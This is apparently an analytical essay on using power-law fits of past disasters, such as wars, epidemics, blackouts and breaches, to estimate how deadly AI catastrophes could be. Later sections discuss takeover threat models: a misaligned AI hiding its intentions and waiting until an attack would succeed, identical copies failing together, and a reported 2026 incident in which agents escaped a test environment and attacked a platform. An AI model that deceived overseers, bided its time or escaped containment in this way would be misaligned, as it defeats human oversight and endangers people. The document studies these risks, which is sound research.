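A heavier tail doesn't imply that the reforms made extreme accidents more likely. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents above some cost, ten of them at least ten times that cost, so β is 1. Now suppose that reforms prevent 80 of the 90 smaller accidents and five of the ten larger ones. Five of the remaining 15 are large, so β falls to 0.48 even though large accidents are half as common. Reforms that work better on moderate accidents than on severe ones will make the tail look heavier while still reducing the danger. The estimate after 1979 also depends heavily on two accidents, which happened in different countries and involved different types of reactor.

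### Blackouts and data breaches

Power blackouts have a thinner tail. Clauset and colleagues included 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002 among their 24 data sets, measuring each by the number of customers who lost power. For the tail, about 59 blackouts above 230,000 customers, they estimated an α of 2.3 ± 0.3, so β is 1.3. They could not rule out a lognormal distribution for the blackouts or for nearly all their other data sets.

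Large blackouts spread because a failed line pushes its load onto others, which may then fail too. Engineers and regulators have worked on this problem for decades, but *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found that large blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. Demand for electricity grew over the same period, so utilities may have used some of the benefit of better equipment to run the grid closer to its limits.

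Data breaches have the heaviest tail of all these records. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches and the Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) studied breaches of more than 50,000 personal records from 2000 to 2015. They estimated that β fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, meaning the tail got heavier. They capped their power law at the largest possible breach, which they estimated at about 200 million records and expected to grow by half in five years.

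The bound failed almost at once, when Yahoo disclosed in September 2016 that a breach had affected 500 million accounts. It later admitted that another had affected all three billion of its accounts. Both breaches had happened before the study's data ended, but nobody outside the company had known about them. An upper bound inferred from the largest recorded events can be too low if the record is incomplete, and companies have reasons to hide their worst failures.

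Researchers also disagree about whether data breaches are getting larger or more frequent. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest (2016) fitted a lognormal distribution to the sizes of US breaches and found no increase in size or frequency over a decade. They argued that a few huge breaches had made the problem seem to be getting worse, as often happens with random draws from a heavy-tailed distribution.

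### Deaths, money and other units

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's accident data are the only records of deaths in this section. The data come from an international disaster database, which lists 1,062 "miscellaneous accidents", such as fires, explosions and collapsed buildings, from 1900 to 2013. For accidents with more than 100 deaths, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found a density exponent of 1.81 ± 0.12, so β is 0.81. In that range, about 15% of the accidents above a given death toll should have at least ten times that toll.

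| Record | Unit of size | β | Share of tail events at least ten times a given size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share prices, five-minute changes | Change relative to usual volatility | 3 | 0.1% |
| Intraday market drawdowns | Fall relative to the previous day's volatility | 4 to 5 | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| Economic disasters | Normal output divided by output in the disaster | 4 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear accidents after 1979 | Dollars | 0.5 to 0.6 | 25% to 32% |
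| US blackouts | Customers without power | 1.3 | 5% |
| Data breaches, 2015 | Personal records | 0.37 | 43%, well below the upper bound |
| Miscellaneous accidents | Deaths | 0.81 | 15% |

Only the nuclear record is in dollars. The market and output figures measure relative financial losses, and the blackout and breach figures count the people or accounts affected. Most people affected by blackouts and breaches are not physically harmed.

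Deaths in accidents don't rise steadily with cost, so an analyst can't use a fixed rule to convert a β for cost into a β for deaths. If deaths were proportional to cost raised to the power k, the β for deaths would be the β for cost divided by k. With k = 2, for example, a β of 1 for cost would become a β of 0.5 for deaths. But the Fukushima accident cost far more than the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal and killed fewer people. The Bhopal leak killed thousands, and the company responsible settled for $470 million. Fukushima cost more than $100 billion, and the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, although the evacuation killed many more.

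The records also differ in what counts as one observation. Each financial observation is a price change over five minutes, and most of those intervals contain no crash, whereas each nuclear observation is a whole accident. Averaging the β of 3 for price changes with the β of 0.55 for accidents would describe neither.

Pooling different kinds of disasters can mislead even when all of them are measured in deaths. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti also fitted all 16,295 disasters in the database together, including droughts, floods and epidemics, and found a β of 0.48 above 5,000 deaths. Miscellaneous accidents make up 6.5% of those disasters but only 0.16% of the deaths, so the pooled exponent describes natural disasters almost entirely. Applying it to technological accidents would imply that, in the tail, a third of accidents above a given size are at least ten times that size, which is twice the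 share that the accident record supports.

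## How to choose a comparison class for AI and decide its weight

Records of past disasters give power-law exponents from about 0.3 for epidemics to 3 or more for market prices, so the choice of record can matter more than how the exponent is fitted. A record is most useful if an AI disaster would grow the way the disasters in it did. The first step is therefore to understand why disaster sizes follow a power law.

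### Processes that produce power laws

Many unrelated processes produce power laws. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) lists many of them and suggests that power laws are common because "many roads lead to them". *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, reports that a unified theory probably doesn't exist. Two disaster records can share an exponent and have nothing else in common, so a curve fitted to past disasters applies to AI only if the process that produced them does too.

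Some processes work by repeated multiplication. If epidemics grow steadily and have a constant chance of ending, their sizes follow a power law, as the formula β = s/g showed. Multiplying a fixed number of random factors gives a lognormal instead, but the two are easily confused. In Newman's example, 100 random numbers are multiplied together, each typically varying up or down by a factor of about 2.7, and the distribution of the product looks like a power law over more than four orders of magnitude. If something also stops the product from falling below a minimum, the distribution becomes a true power law, so a limit on the smallest events can affect how common the largest ones are.

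Other power laws come from systems near a critical point, where a small disturbance can spread to any distance. Newman illustrates this with a grid whose squares are coloured at random. If few squares are coloured, they form small, separate clusters, and if most are, nearly all join one cluster that spans the grid. Clusters of every size appear, and their sizes follow a power law, only when about 59.3% of the squares are coloured.

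Real systems are unlikely to sit at such an exact value by chance, but some may move towards it. In a simple model of forest fires, trees fill the empty squares of a grid until one large cluster forms, then lightning burns it down and the forest thins out. The forest stays close to the critical density, and the fire sizes have a β of about 0.19 up to a limit set by the grid's size. Physicists call this self-organized criticality. *A Master Equation for Power Laws* (2022) says it is debatable how widely this idea applies.

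Good design can also produce a power law. Suppose a forester who wants as much timber as possible plants trees in blocks separated by firebreaks. The best layout has smaller blocks where fires start more often. Carlson and Doyle, whose work Newman describes, showed that fire sizes then roughly follow a power law. The layout works only if the forester knows where fires tend to start.

A power law can even come from mixing unlike events. Suppose that disasters come in several kinds, each with its own typical death toll, and that each kind is ten times as deadly as the last and a quarter as common. The pooled record will look roughly like a power law with β = 0.6, although no single kind has a heavy tail. In one exact version, the tolls of each kind follow an exponential curve, and the rates λ of those curves vary between kinds according to a gamma distribution with shape β and rate σ. The pooled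 survival function is

S(x) = (1 + x/σ)^(−β)

which is a generalized Pareto distribution. Extending this curve beyond the deadliest kind of disaster would be a mistake, because nothing exists there to continue it.

When cities or websites grow in proportion to their size and new ones keep appearing, their sizes follow a power law whose β is always above 1. Most estimates of β for wars and epidemics are below 1, so this well-known process can't explain most of the deadliest disasters.

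### Which AI disasters would grow like past ones

An AI-aided epidemic is the closest match, because it would grow by the same process as a natural one and only the parameters would change. If a designer doubled the growth rate g and left the risk of stopping s unchanged, β would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Among outbreaks that reach a given size, the share that grow to at least a thousand times that size would then rise from 1.6% to 13%. The analyst can therefore start from the historical β and adjust it for specific reasons.

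AI-driven war may escalate as other wars do, through random jumps in intensity from one period to the next. Automated forces that respond to each other within seconds could make these jumps more frequent, which would widen the range of outcomes. They could also end a war sooner. The record of past wars is a reasonable comparison class for AI-driven war, but it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

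Robin Hanson (2007) points out in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that modern production needs continuous supplies of electricity, water, food and transport, and that a long failure of any one can bring down the rest. Blackouts have a fairly thin tail, with a β of 1.3 for customers affected, but that record comes from grids whose operators mostly failed separately. If many utilities relied on the same AI model, one fault could disrupt all of them at once, and safeguards that stop failures from spreading between utilities would not prevent it.

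A takeover by a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, has no obvious counterpart in the disaster records. Such a system might copy itself as a virus does, but the power law for epidemics depends on the risk of stopping remaining constant as the epidemic grows. A system that could plan would try to reduce its risk of being stopped.

The nearest analogies come from biology. Jacob Steinhardt explains in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that most predators don't wipe out their prey because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become scarce. The exceptions are mostly newcomers with other things to eat, such as the humans who reached Australia and the Americas, where most of the large mammals then died out. Similarly, an AI system that could keep itself running without people would not be limited by a fall in their numbers.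 The analogy is a good reason to take the possibility of AI wiping people out seriously, but it can't be used to estimate a power-law exponent, because the extinctions don't provide a record of death tolls.

### Adding the routes together

AI can cause disasters by different routes, so an analyst should estimate a curve for each route and add the frequencies. Suppose, for illustration, that each century AI causes ten accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, with β = 0.8, and one epidemic of that size, with β = 0.5.

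| Deaths, at least | Accidents per century | Epidemics per century | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 million | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 1 billion | 0.00016 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |

Accidents are ten times as common as epidemics at the threshold, but epidemics are six times as common at a billion deaths. The combined curve isn't a power law, because its local tail exponent falls from 0.73 over the first thousandfold step to 0.60 over the second. It falls because epidemics, which have the heavier tail, make up a larger share of the deadlier events.

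This makes it hard to estimate the severity distribution from early AI disasters. Nearly all of them would be accidents, and an exponent fitted to them would describe accidents, which hardly contribute to the most severe events.

### Base rates from past catastrophes

Steinhardt, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, instead pooled every kind of disaster that has killed a large share of humanity. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters and found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive when they began. No technological disaster was large enough to qualify. Seventeen of the 85 events killed at least 1% within a decade, and 11 of those have happened since 1500, a rate of about 0.02 per year.

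For catastrophes that kill more than 1% of the population, he found that frequency is roughly proportional to 1/size, which means β is about 1. Catastrophes that kill at least 10% should therefore happen about 0.002 times per year, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

The estimate for 10% depends on very few events. Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists all 17, and only the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%), both before 1500, killed more than a tenth of humanity. The maximum-likelihood formula gives a β of 1.4 ± 0.3 for all 17 shares, reasonably close to Steinhardt's 1. For the 11 events since 1500 it gives 2.7 ± 0.8, because the largest of them, the Second World War, killed only 3.1%.

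Steinhardt's estimate combines the frequency of the modern events with a slope that depends on the two older ones. Counting two events in about 2,000 years gives 0.001 per year, half his estimate. Using only the events since 1500 for both frequency and slope gives about 0.00005 per year.

The curve is flatter below 1%. Events that killed at least 0.1% happened 0.08 times per year, while a 1/size rule predicts 0.2, so the local exponent between 0.1% and 1% is about 0.6. Steinhardt suggests that the true curve may be lognormal or that historians missed many of the smaller events. Missing events are part of the explanation, since recorded famines become more common in the 1900s, when better farming should have made them rarer.

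Steinhardt looks for features that AI shares with the causes of past catastrophes. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, as new diseases and invasive species do, and it may learn to coordinate in large groups, as armies do. No earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale, which he counts as evidence that AI is less dangerous, but he notes that almost none could both copy itself and coordinate. The historical record implies a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in 25 years, and he expects AI to add ten percentage points. Two-thirds of the 15% total is therefore his judgement about AI.

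### From mass death to extinction

Hanson, who doesn't discuss AI, extrapolated the power law to human extinction. The published exponents he collected for deaths, which he calls α but are β in the notation used here, are 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 0.58 for hurricanes, 0.41 for earthquakes and wars, and 0.26 for whooping cough and measles. He concluded that when β is below 1, as it is for wars, most of the expected deaths come from events that kill a large part of humanity.

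His estimate of the chance of extinction depends on what happens near the top of the curve. In one version, an event of strength S kills S people until it reaches the whole population, T, and anything stronger kills everyone. With an exponent like that of wars, this gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year. In the other version, people differ in how well they can survive, and the number of deaths D is given by

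1/D = 1/S + 1/T

The number of survivors is then T²/(S + T), so halving a small group of survivors takes an event about twice as strong. The chance that an event kills everyone falls below 1 in 3 million per year. Hanson assumes humanity needs about 100 survivors living close together, and he puts the chance that an event leaves fewer than 100 people at 1 in 500,000.

Hanson's formula bends much more sharply than Cirillo and Taleb's transformation. With β = 0.53, a disaster that has killed 10% of humanity has a 0.016% chance of leaving 5,000 or fewer survivors under Hanson's formula, compared with 7% under Cirillo and Taleb's transformation.

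We can't use past events to test the top of the curve, so the choice should depend on the hazard. Hanson's second version suits a disaster that some people escape because they live far away, have stored food or are resistant. It is much less suited to an opponent that searches for survivors, because isolation would protect them only until it found them. Hanson calls his analysis "very crude and initial", and his β of 0.41 for wars implies a heavier tail than Clauset's 0.53. His most useful result for AI is that the assumption about survivors can change the answer by a factor of 500 or more.

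### Comparisons with species, inventions and products

Freitas-Groff uses several comparison classes, not only disasters. His priors for human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. The table gives his weighted averages for a period of 50 years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counts | Weighted mean | Highest estimate |
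|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Extinctions so far, combined with a prior | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Current AI systems | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Other proposed extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, bioweapons and similar causes | 0.005% | 0.06% |

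He gives the most weight to intelligent species and the next most to other extinction threats. The averages for these two classes differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the weights largely determine the answer. He chose the weights by judgement and invites readers to try their own.

Estimates within a class also depend heavily on which cases are counted. About 67% of the genera of very large animals died out after humans arrived. Humans are one of four living genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other three, so he divides by four and gets 17%. Dividing by all 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%, and we can't tell from biology which animals to count as the relevant newcomers.

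The figure for inventions depends on a similar choice. No invention has caused human extinction, and the prior that Freitas-Groff uses, known as Beta(0.5, 0.5), then gives the next one a chance of

0.5 / (n + 1)

where n is the number of earlier inventions that seemed threatening. A list of seven gives 6%, and a list of 80 gives 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. A uniform prior would roughly double both figures. With no extinctions to count, the estimate reflects only the length of the list and the choice of prior.

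Only the last two classes in the table use severity curves like those fitted to wars and epidemics. One estimate for other extinction threats assumes that deaths from bioweapons follow a power law. For current AI systems, Freitas-Groff extrapolates from recorded incidents to eight billion deaths and calls the result a "poor fit". By contrast, a 2.3% rate of product defects measures how often things go wrong rather than how many people die, because defective products rarely kill anyone.

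All of these figures also cover only extinction. They give the most severe point on the curve, but don't estimate how often AI might kill a thousand or a million people. AI could also take over without causing extinction. Freitas-Groff's priors for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control run from 5% to 60%, far above his priors for extinction.

### Whether any past events are similar enough

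In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think estimates like these can't support policy. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class. For car accidents, changing the class might alter the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. They consider political crises harder to estimate, and human extinction by AI much harder still. They argue that we can't learn from extinct animals or deadly accidents whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

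They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics links an impact's energy to its effects, so researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen strike. AI has no comparable record of small events and no comparable theory.

Freitas-Groff anticipates the related complaint that each side will pick the class that suits it, which critics call reference-class tennis. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low number. A high estimate, for example, relies heavily on the effect of humans on other animals. The exercise is useful for this reason, although it helps more to clarify a disagreement than to resolve it.

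A stronger reply is that nobody can avoid having a prior. Suppose a government rejects a $10 billion programme that would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If it cares only about expected costs, it is acting as though the chance without the programme is below 0.2%, even if no official has estimated it. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if that risk is so uncertain.

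Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom, and they favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. This is a defensible view about how governments should justify themselves, but it still relies on an implicit prior, because a policy that is worthwhile at negligible risk may be far too weak if the risk is high.

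Their objection is persuasive against a precise probability of extinction by takeover, but it is much weaker against an estimate of how far an AI-designed virus would spread, since epidemics are a real reference class for that.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to assess the risk of events that have no precedent. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They suggest that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

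Steinhardt distrusts scenarios as evidence because most are too specific to be probable. They are useful for finding routes to disaster that a historical list would omit, such as a fault shared by many power grids. But the probabilities experts assign them are still judgements, and a long list of vivid scenarios can make the total risk look larger than it is.

### When the process is changing

A historical frequency is a good forecast only if the process behind it stays the same. Weapons and population changed over two centuries, yet Clauset couldn't distinguish the record of wars from the output of an unchanging process. We shouldn't assume that the process behind AI-caused disasters will stay the same.

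Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI progress for the evaluation organization METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, now reaches up to 27 hours for public models, and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

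Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks exaggerate, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work and improving more slowly. But even the company data show rapid change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

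Growth of this kind can quickly make a past frequency useless. Suppose AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths now happen at a rate of 0.1 per year. We should expect one in the next decade if that rate stays constant, but about nine if it doubles every two years.

Making each disaster deadlier increases the frequency of large disasters by less when the tail is heavier. If every disaster became ten times as deadly, disasters above any given size in the tail would become about four times as frequent with β = 0.6 (10^0.6) and about 25 times as frequent with β = 1.4 (10^1.4).

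None of this gives a growth rate for deaths. A model that can finish a 27-hour programming task isn't 27 times as likely to cause a disaster as one that can finish a one-hour task. Safeguards change too, and OpenAI reports that its recorded staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026. Because human contact and immunity change slowly, an analyst can reasonably use a β from epidemics while treating the frequency of AI disasters as unknown and probably rising.

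Steinhardt raises the possibility that the rate of catastrophes should be measured per doubling of the world economy rather than per calendar year. The economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between AD 1 and 1900, so if that rate were constant, the two periods should contain about the same number of catastrophes. His list of events that killed at least 1% of the world's population has 12 in the earlier period and four in the later one, and the earlier count is probably too low. Economic growth therefore doesn't seem to have driven past catastrophes. But none of them came from a technology improving as quickly as AI is, so the comparison gives only limited reassurance about its risks.

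### Averaging over models that disagree

An analyst who has considered several comparison classes will usually still be unsure which to trust. The standard method, as with rival curves, is to take a weighted average of their estimates. Adding the estimates, as for separate routes, would be wrong because they are rival answers to the same question.

Suppose someone has 99% credence in a model that puts the risk of extinction at 0.004% and 1% credence in a model that puts it at 6%. These figures are close to the averages for two of Freitas-Groff's classes, other extinction threats and intelligent species. The average is

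0.99 × 0.004% + 0.01 × 6% = 0.064%

This is 16 times the favoured model's figure, and 94% of it comes from the model that the person thinks is almost certainly wrong.

| Credence in the 6% model | Average risk | Share of the average from that model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.064% | 94% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 99% |

The calculation shows that a good argument for a low-risk model isn't enough to justify a very low estimate. To get the average down to 0.01%, the person must be 99.9% sure that the 6% model is wrong, and few arguments about AI deserve that much confidence. Refining the favoured model hardly helps, because even if its figure fell to zero, the average would only drop to 0.06%. Checking whether the 6% model is right would be more useful.

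The calculation provides no evidence for the 6% model, though, because both the 6% and the 1% credence are inputs. The average is almost proportional to each, so if someone picked 1% because it sounded modest, the average is just as arbitrary.

Adding models "to be safe" also pushes the average up. An extra model with a high figure can multiply a small average many times over, while one with a figure of zero and a credence of 50% can only halve it. A model therefore needs independent support, such as a mechanism known to operate in a similar case, before it gets any weight. Otherwise anyone could raise the average by inventing a model with a high figure and giving it a credence of 1%.

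Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that the chance of error in a risk assessment often dominates when the risk is small and the stakes are high. They draw the opposite lesson, arguing that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice ends up with a guess. They are right about that, but leaving out the chance of error amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is worse.

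Freitas-Groff's results show how much the method of averaging matters. Over 50 years, the weighted arithmetic mean of his extinction estimates is about 4%, while the geometric mean is 0.03%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. A single zero would make it zero, so he replaced the zeros with the next-lowest figure.

We will learn little about the right weights by waiting. If the 6% were a risk per decade, a decade without extinction would only lower a 1% credence in that model to 0.94%.

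Averaging also changes the shape of the severity distribution. A model in which AI kills either everyone or no one adds the same amount to the chance of at least a million deaths, at least 100 million and at least eight billion. Giving such a model even a little weight flattens the combined curve near the highest death tolls, whatever exponent the historical records support.

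## Whether AI risk could be spikier than a power law

A model in which AI kills either everyone or no one flattens the severity distribution near its top, and the local tail exponent measures by how much. For two death tolls x₁ and x₂, with x₂ the larger, it is

β(x₁, x₂) = ln[S(x₁) / S(x₂)] / ln(x₂ / x₁)

Under a power law, the local exponent is the same for any two tolls x₁ and x₂. If nearly every disaster that reaches x₁ also reaches the larger toll x₂, the probabilities of reaching each toll are almost equal and the local exponent is close to zero. AI risk is spikier than a power law if its local exponent near the highest tolls is well below the values found for wars and epidemics.

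Suppose that the more familiar kinds of AI disaster, such as AI-driven wars, follow a power law with an exponent β of 0.53 and have a 1% chance over some period of killing at least 10% of humanity. They then have a 0.3% chance of killing everyone. Adding a separate 3% chance that a misaligned system kills everyone raises the chance of losing at least 10% of humanity to 4% and the chance of losing everyone to 3.3%. The local exponent between those two death tolls therefore drops from 0.53 to log₁₀(4/3.3), or about 0.08.

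| Step in death toll | Power law alone | With the 3% chance of extinction added |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 to 800,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 800,000 to 8 million | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 8 million to 80 million | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 80 million to 800 million | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 800 million to 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.08 |

The added risk barely changes the exponent among smaller disasters. An analyst would need records of almost 3,000 of them to tell an exponent of 0.51 from one of 0.53 with any confidence, so a good fit to small AI disasters can't rule out a spike at the top. Even an added extinction risk of only 0.3% lowers the exponent over the last step to 0.34.

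The limited size of the population should make an ordinary curve steeper near the top. With Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, about 7% of disasters that kill a tenth of humanity leave 5,000 or fewer survivors, a local exponent of 1.1. Adding the 3% chance of extinction lowers the exponent to 0.11. Anyone who accepts a 3% chance of extinction by a separate route can therefore mostly ignore how the ordinary curve bends. The dragon kings that Sornette looks for in market crashes also rely on a separate mechanism, but that idea can be tested against records of past crashes.

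### Grilo and Dickens on a 6% risk

Vasco Grilo and Michael Dickens argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dickens had written that unaligned AI was his most likely cause of death. When Grilo asked him for probabilities, Dickens roughly estimated a 30% chance that AI causes extinction and a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% risk of extinction over the decade.

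He then worked backwards to smaller disasters. He wrote that power laws fitted to battle deaths have an average exponent of 1.60, so a war has a 0.1^1.60, or 2.51%, chance of becoming ten times as deadly. If the chance of losing everyone is 6%, the chance of losing at least 10% of people would be 6% divided by 2.51%, which is 239%. Grilo called this impossibly high and suggested that Dickens's extinction estimate didn't fit the way catastrophes are distributed.

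The 1.60 comes from Stephen Clare and Rani Martin's review and is a density exponent. They write the power law as P(x) ∝ x^(−α) and say the mean is infinite when α is below 2, which is true of α but not of β. Bear Braumoeller's figures, which they quote, confirm that 1.60 is a density exponent. From a war twice as deadly as the Second World War to one that kills eight billion people, the toll grows about 240-fold and his probability falls by a factor of 17, which implies a β of about 0.51. With a β of 1.60, the probability would have fallen by a factor of about 6,500.

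Grilo used α where he needed β, so his 2.51% is ten times too small. With β = 0.60, the chance of a tenfold increase is 25.1%, and the implied chance of losing at least 10% of humanity is 6% divided by 25.1%, or 24%. The contradiction disappears because 24% is high but possible.

Dickens didn't notice the error. He said he liked the model but disagreed with it because he found it most plausible that superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one. He thought power laws often fit mixtures of different kinds of events, such as mass deaths from all causes, but saw little reason to expect one for AI. He estimated a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 10% of the population in the next ten years, for example if a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons and the AI bombed a number of cities.

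Grilo replied that he had meant a loss of at least 10%, which includes extinction and so can't be less likely than it. He guessed that Dickens's figure for this was only slightly above 6%. Adding Dickens's two numbers gives 6.1%, and the local exponent between a tenth of humanity and all of it is

log₁₀(6.1 / 6) = 0.007

The war record gives an exponent of 0.53. Dickens thinks that about 98% of AI disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, whereas the corrected power law gives 25%. To match that power law and keep his 6% chance of extinction, he would have to assign an 18% chance to disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, about 180 times his own estimate. Correcting the exponent makes his view coherent, but it is still far spikier than anything in the war record.

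Dickens's low figure for partial disasters from AI, 0.1%, is easy to defend. Depending on how one counts the past catastrophes on Jacob Steinhardt's list, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity from any cause is between 0.05% and 2% per decade, a range that includes Dickens's figure. History doesn't support Dickens's 6% figure in this way, so it has to rest on an argument about superintelligent AI.

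Grilo, by contrast, thinks that power laws usually overestimate the worst outcomes, and he put the probability of extinction from all causes over the same ten years at less than one in a million. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* he reports that the frequency of conflict deaths drops abruptly once they exceed about 0.1% of the world population in a year. Even if that drop is real, it applies to armies fighting each other, while Dickens's 6% concerns a different process.

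### Why few disasters might stop partway

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the same position as Dickens in a comment on the Manifold market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which covers an AI disaster that kills that many people within three months. He wrote that in most such cases AI kills everyone. He thought it was a narrow and unlikely case for an AI to kill about half a billion people and leave the market running, and that the most likely cause would be someone using a weaker AI to make a pandemic.

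Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their reasons in *Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their 2025 book. They mainly argue that damage doesn't grow in proportion to capability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. They also argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They accept that smaller disasters may happen, but expect much less intelligent systems to cause them.

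An AI has a reason to wait if a failed attack would end its chances of taking over. Suppose a misaligned system would have a 10% chance of taking over today and a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 50% risk that its developers will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 30% chance, three times its chance if it acts now. A partial attack would be even worse for it than acting now, because it would warn people without disarming them.

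This argument holds even if AI abilities grow gradually. In an online debate about warning shots, one participant compared the situation to a mutiny. Sailors who plan one keep quiet until they have the numbers to win, so the captain may see no failed attempt before the mutiny, even though discontent has been growing steadily. The participant distinguished an AI's ability to take over from its ability to deceive people and to judge its own strength. If deception and judgement develop earlier, the first real attempt will probably succeed.

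Identical copies of an AI system are another reason to expect extremes. Suppose AI controllers run the power grids of 100 cities, and each grid has a 1% chance per year of a failure that kills 10,000 people. If the failures are independent, about one grid fails per year, and six or more fail in the same year less than once in a thousand years. If the controllers are all copies with the same hidden fault, all 100 grids have a 1% chance per year of failing together and killing a million people. The average toll is 10,000 deaths a year in both cases, but in the second case the deaths come a million at a time, about once a century.

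*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found evidence of such shared failures among AI agents trading in financial markets. When the agents received misleading information, they failed together, and the resulting tracking error was five to seven times as large as the error from random noise alone. Buying models from several companies would not have solved the problem, because two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

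Agents can also coordinate without instructions to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the rest apparently took no part.

Shared failures produce a spike at the number of deaths the copies could cause with what they control, which is a million in the example. The spike would be at eight billion only if the copies controlled, or could seize, enough to kill everyone.

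### Thresholds in capability

A near-binary forecast seems to need some threshold at which the death toll jumps. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a threshold of this kind. Let c be some quantity that varies at random, such as computing power or the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards, and let c₀ be its critical value. Below c₀ the system stays in a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above c₀ it moves to a new state x, whose size grows as the distance past the threshold raised to a power m. If the loss is x raised to a power p, then

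Y = K (c − c₀)^(mp)

where K is a constant. For the loss to exceed y, c must pass the threshold by at least a certain distance, so

P(Y > y) = P(c > c₀ + (y/K)^(1/(mp)))

The tail of the loss therefore depends on how c is distributed. If the distance past the threshold has a power-law tail with exponent γ, the loss has one too, with β = γ/(mp). If c follows a bell curve, the loss has no power-law tail.

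Perrier's theorem is meant to show that the chance of an enormous loss is nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all, which would make a spike. It assumes that the amount by which c must exceed the threshold to cause a loss above y shrinks to zero as y grows. But in the formula Perrier derives, this amount grows with y. If it shrank, a loss above a larger size would be more likely than a loss above a smaller size, which is impossible because every loss above the larger size is also above the smaller one.

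The working example has a related fault. Perrier uses the curve V = x³ − cx, where the system settles at a minimum of V. The minimum is at x = √(c/3), so x grows smoothly from zero as c rises above zero, without a jump.

Perrier also mentions a version in which the state is most extreme just past the threshold, with x proportional to (c − c₀)^(−m). A loss above y then requires c to fall within a distance (K/y)^(1/(mp)) above c₀. The probability of this is roughly proportional to the distance, so the tail is a power law with β = 1/(mp). For m = 1/2 and p = 4, β would be 0.5, close to the figure for wars, but Perrier gives no evidence for any particular value of p. Perrier also equates 1/(mp) with ξ instead of β, which inverts the exponent.

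A threshold alone therefore doesn't produce near-binary outcomes. In both versions, the loss is zero below the threshold and varies widely above it. The distribution has a spike at the top only if barely crossing the threshold kills nearly everyone.

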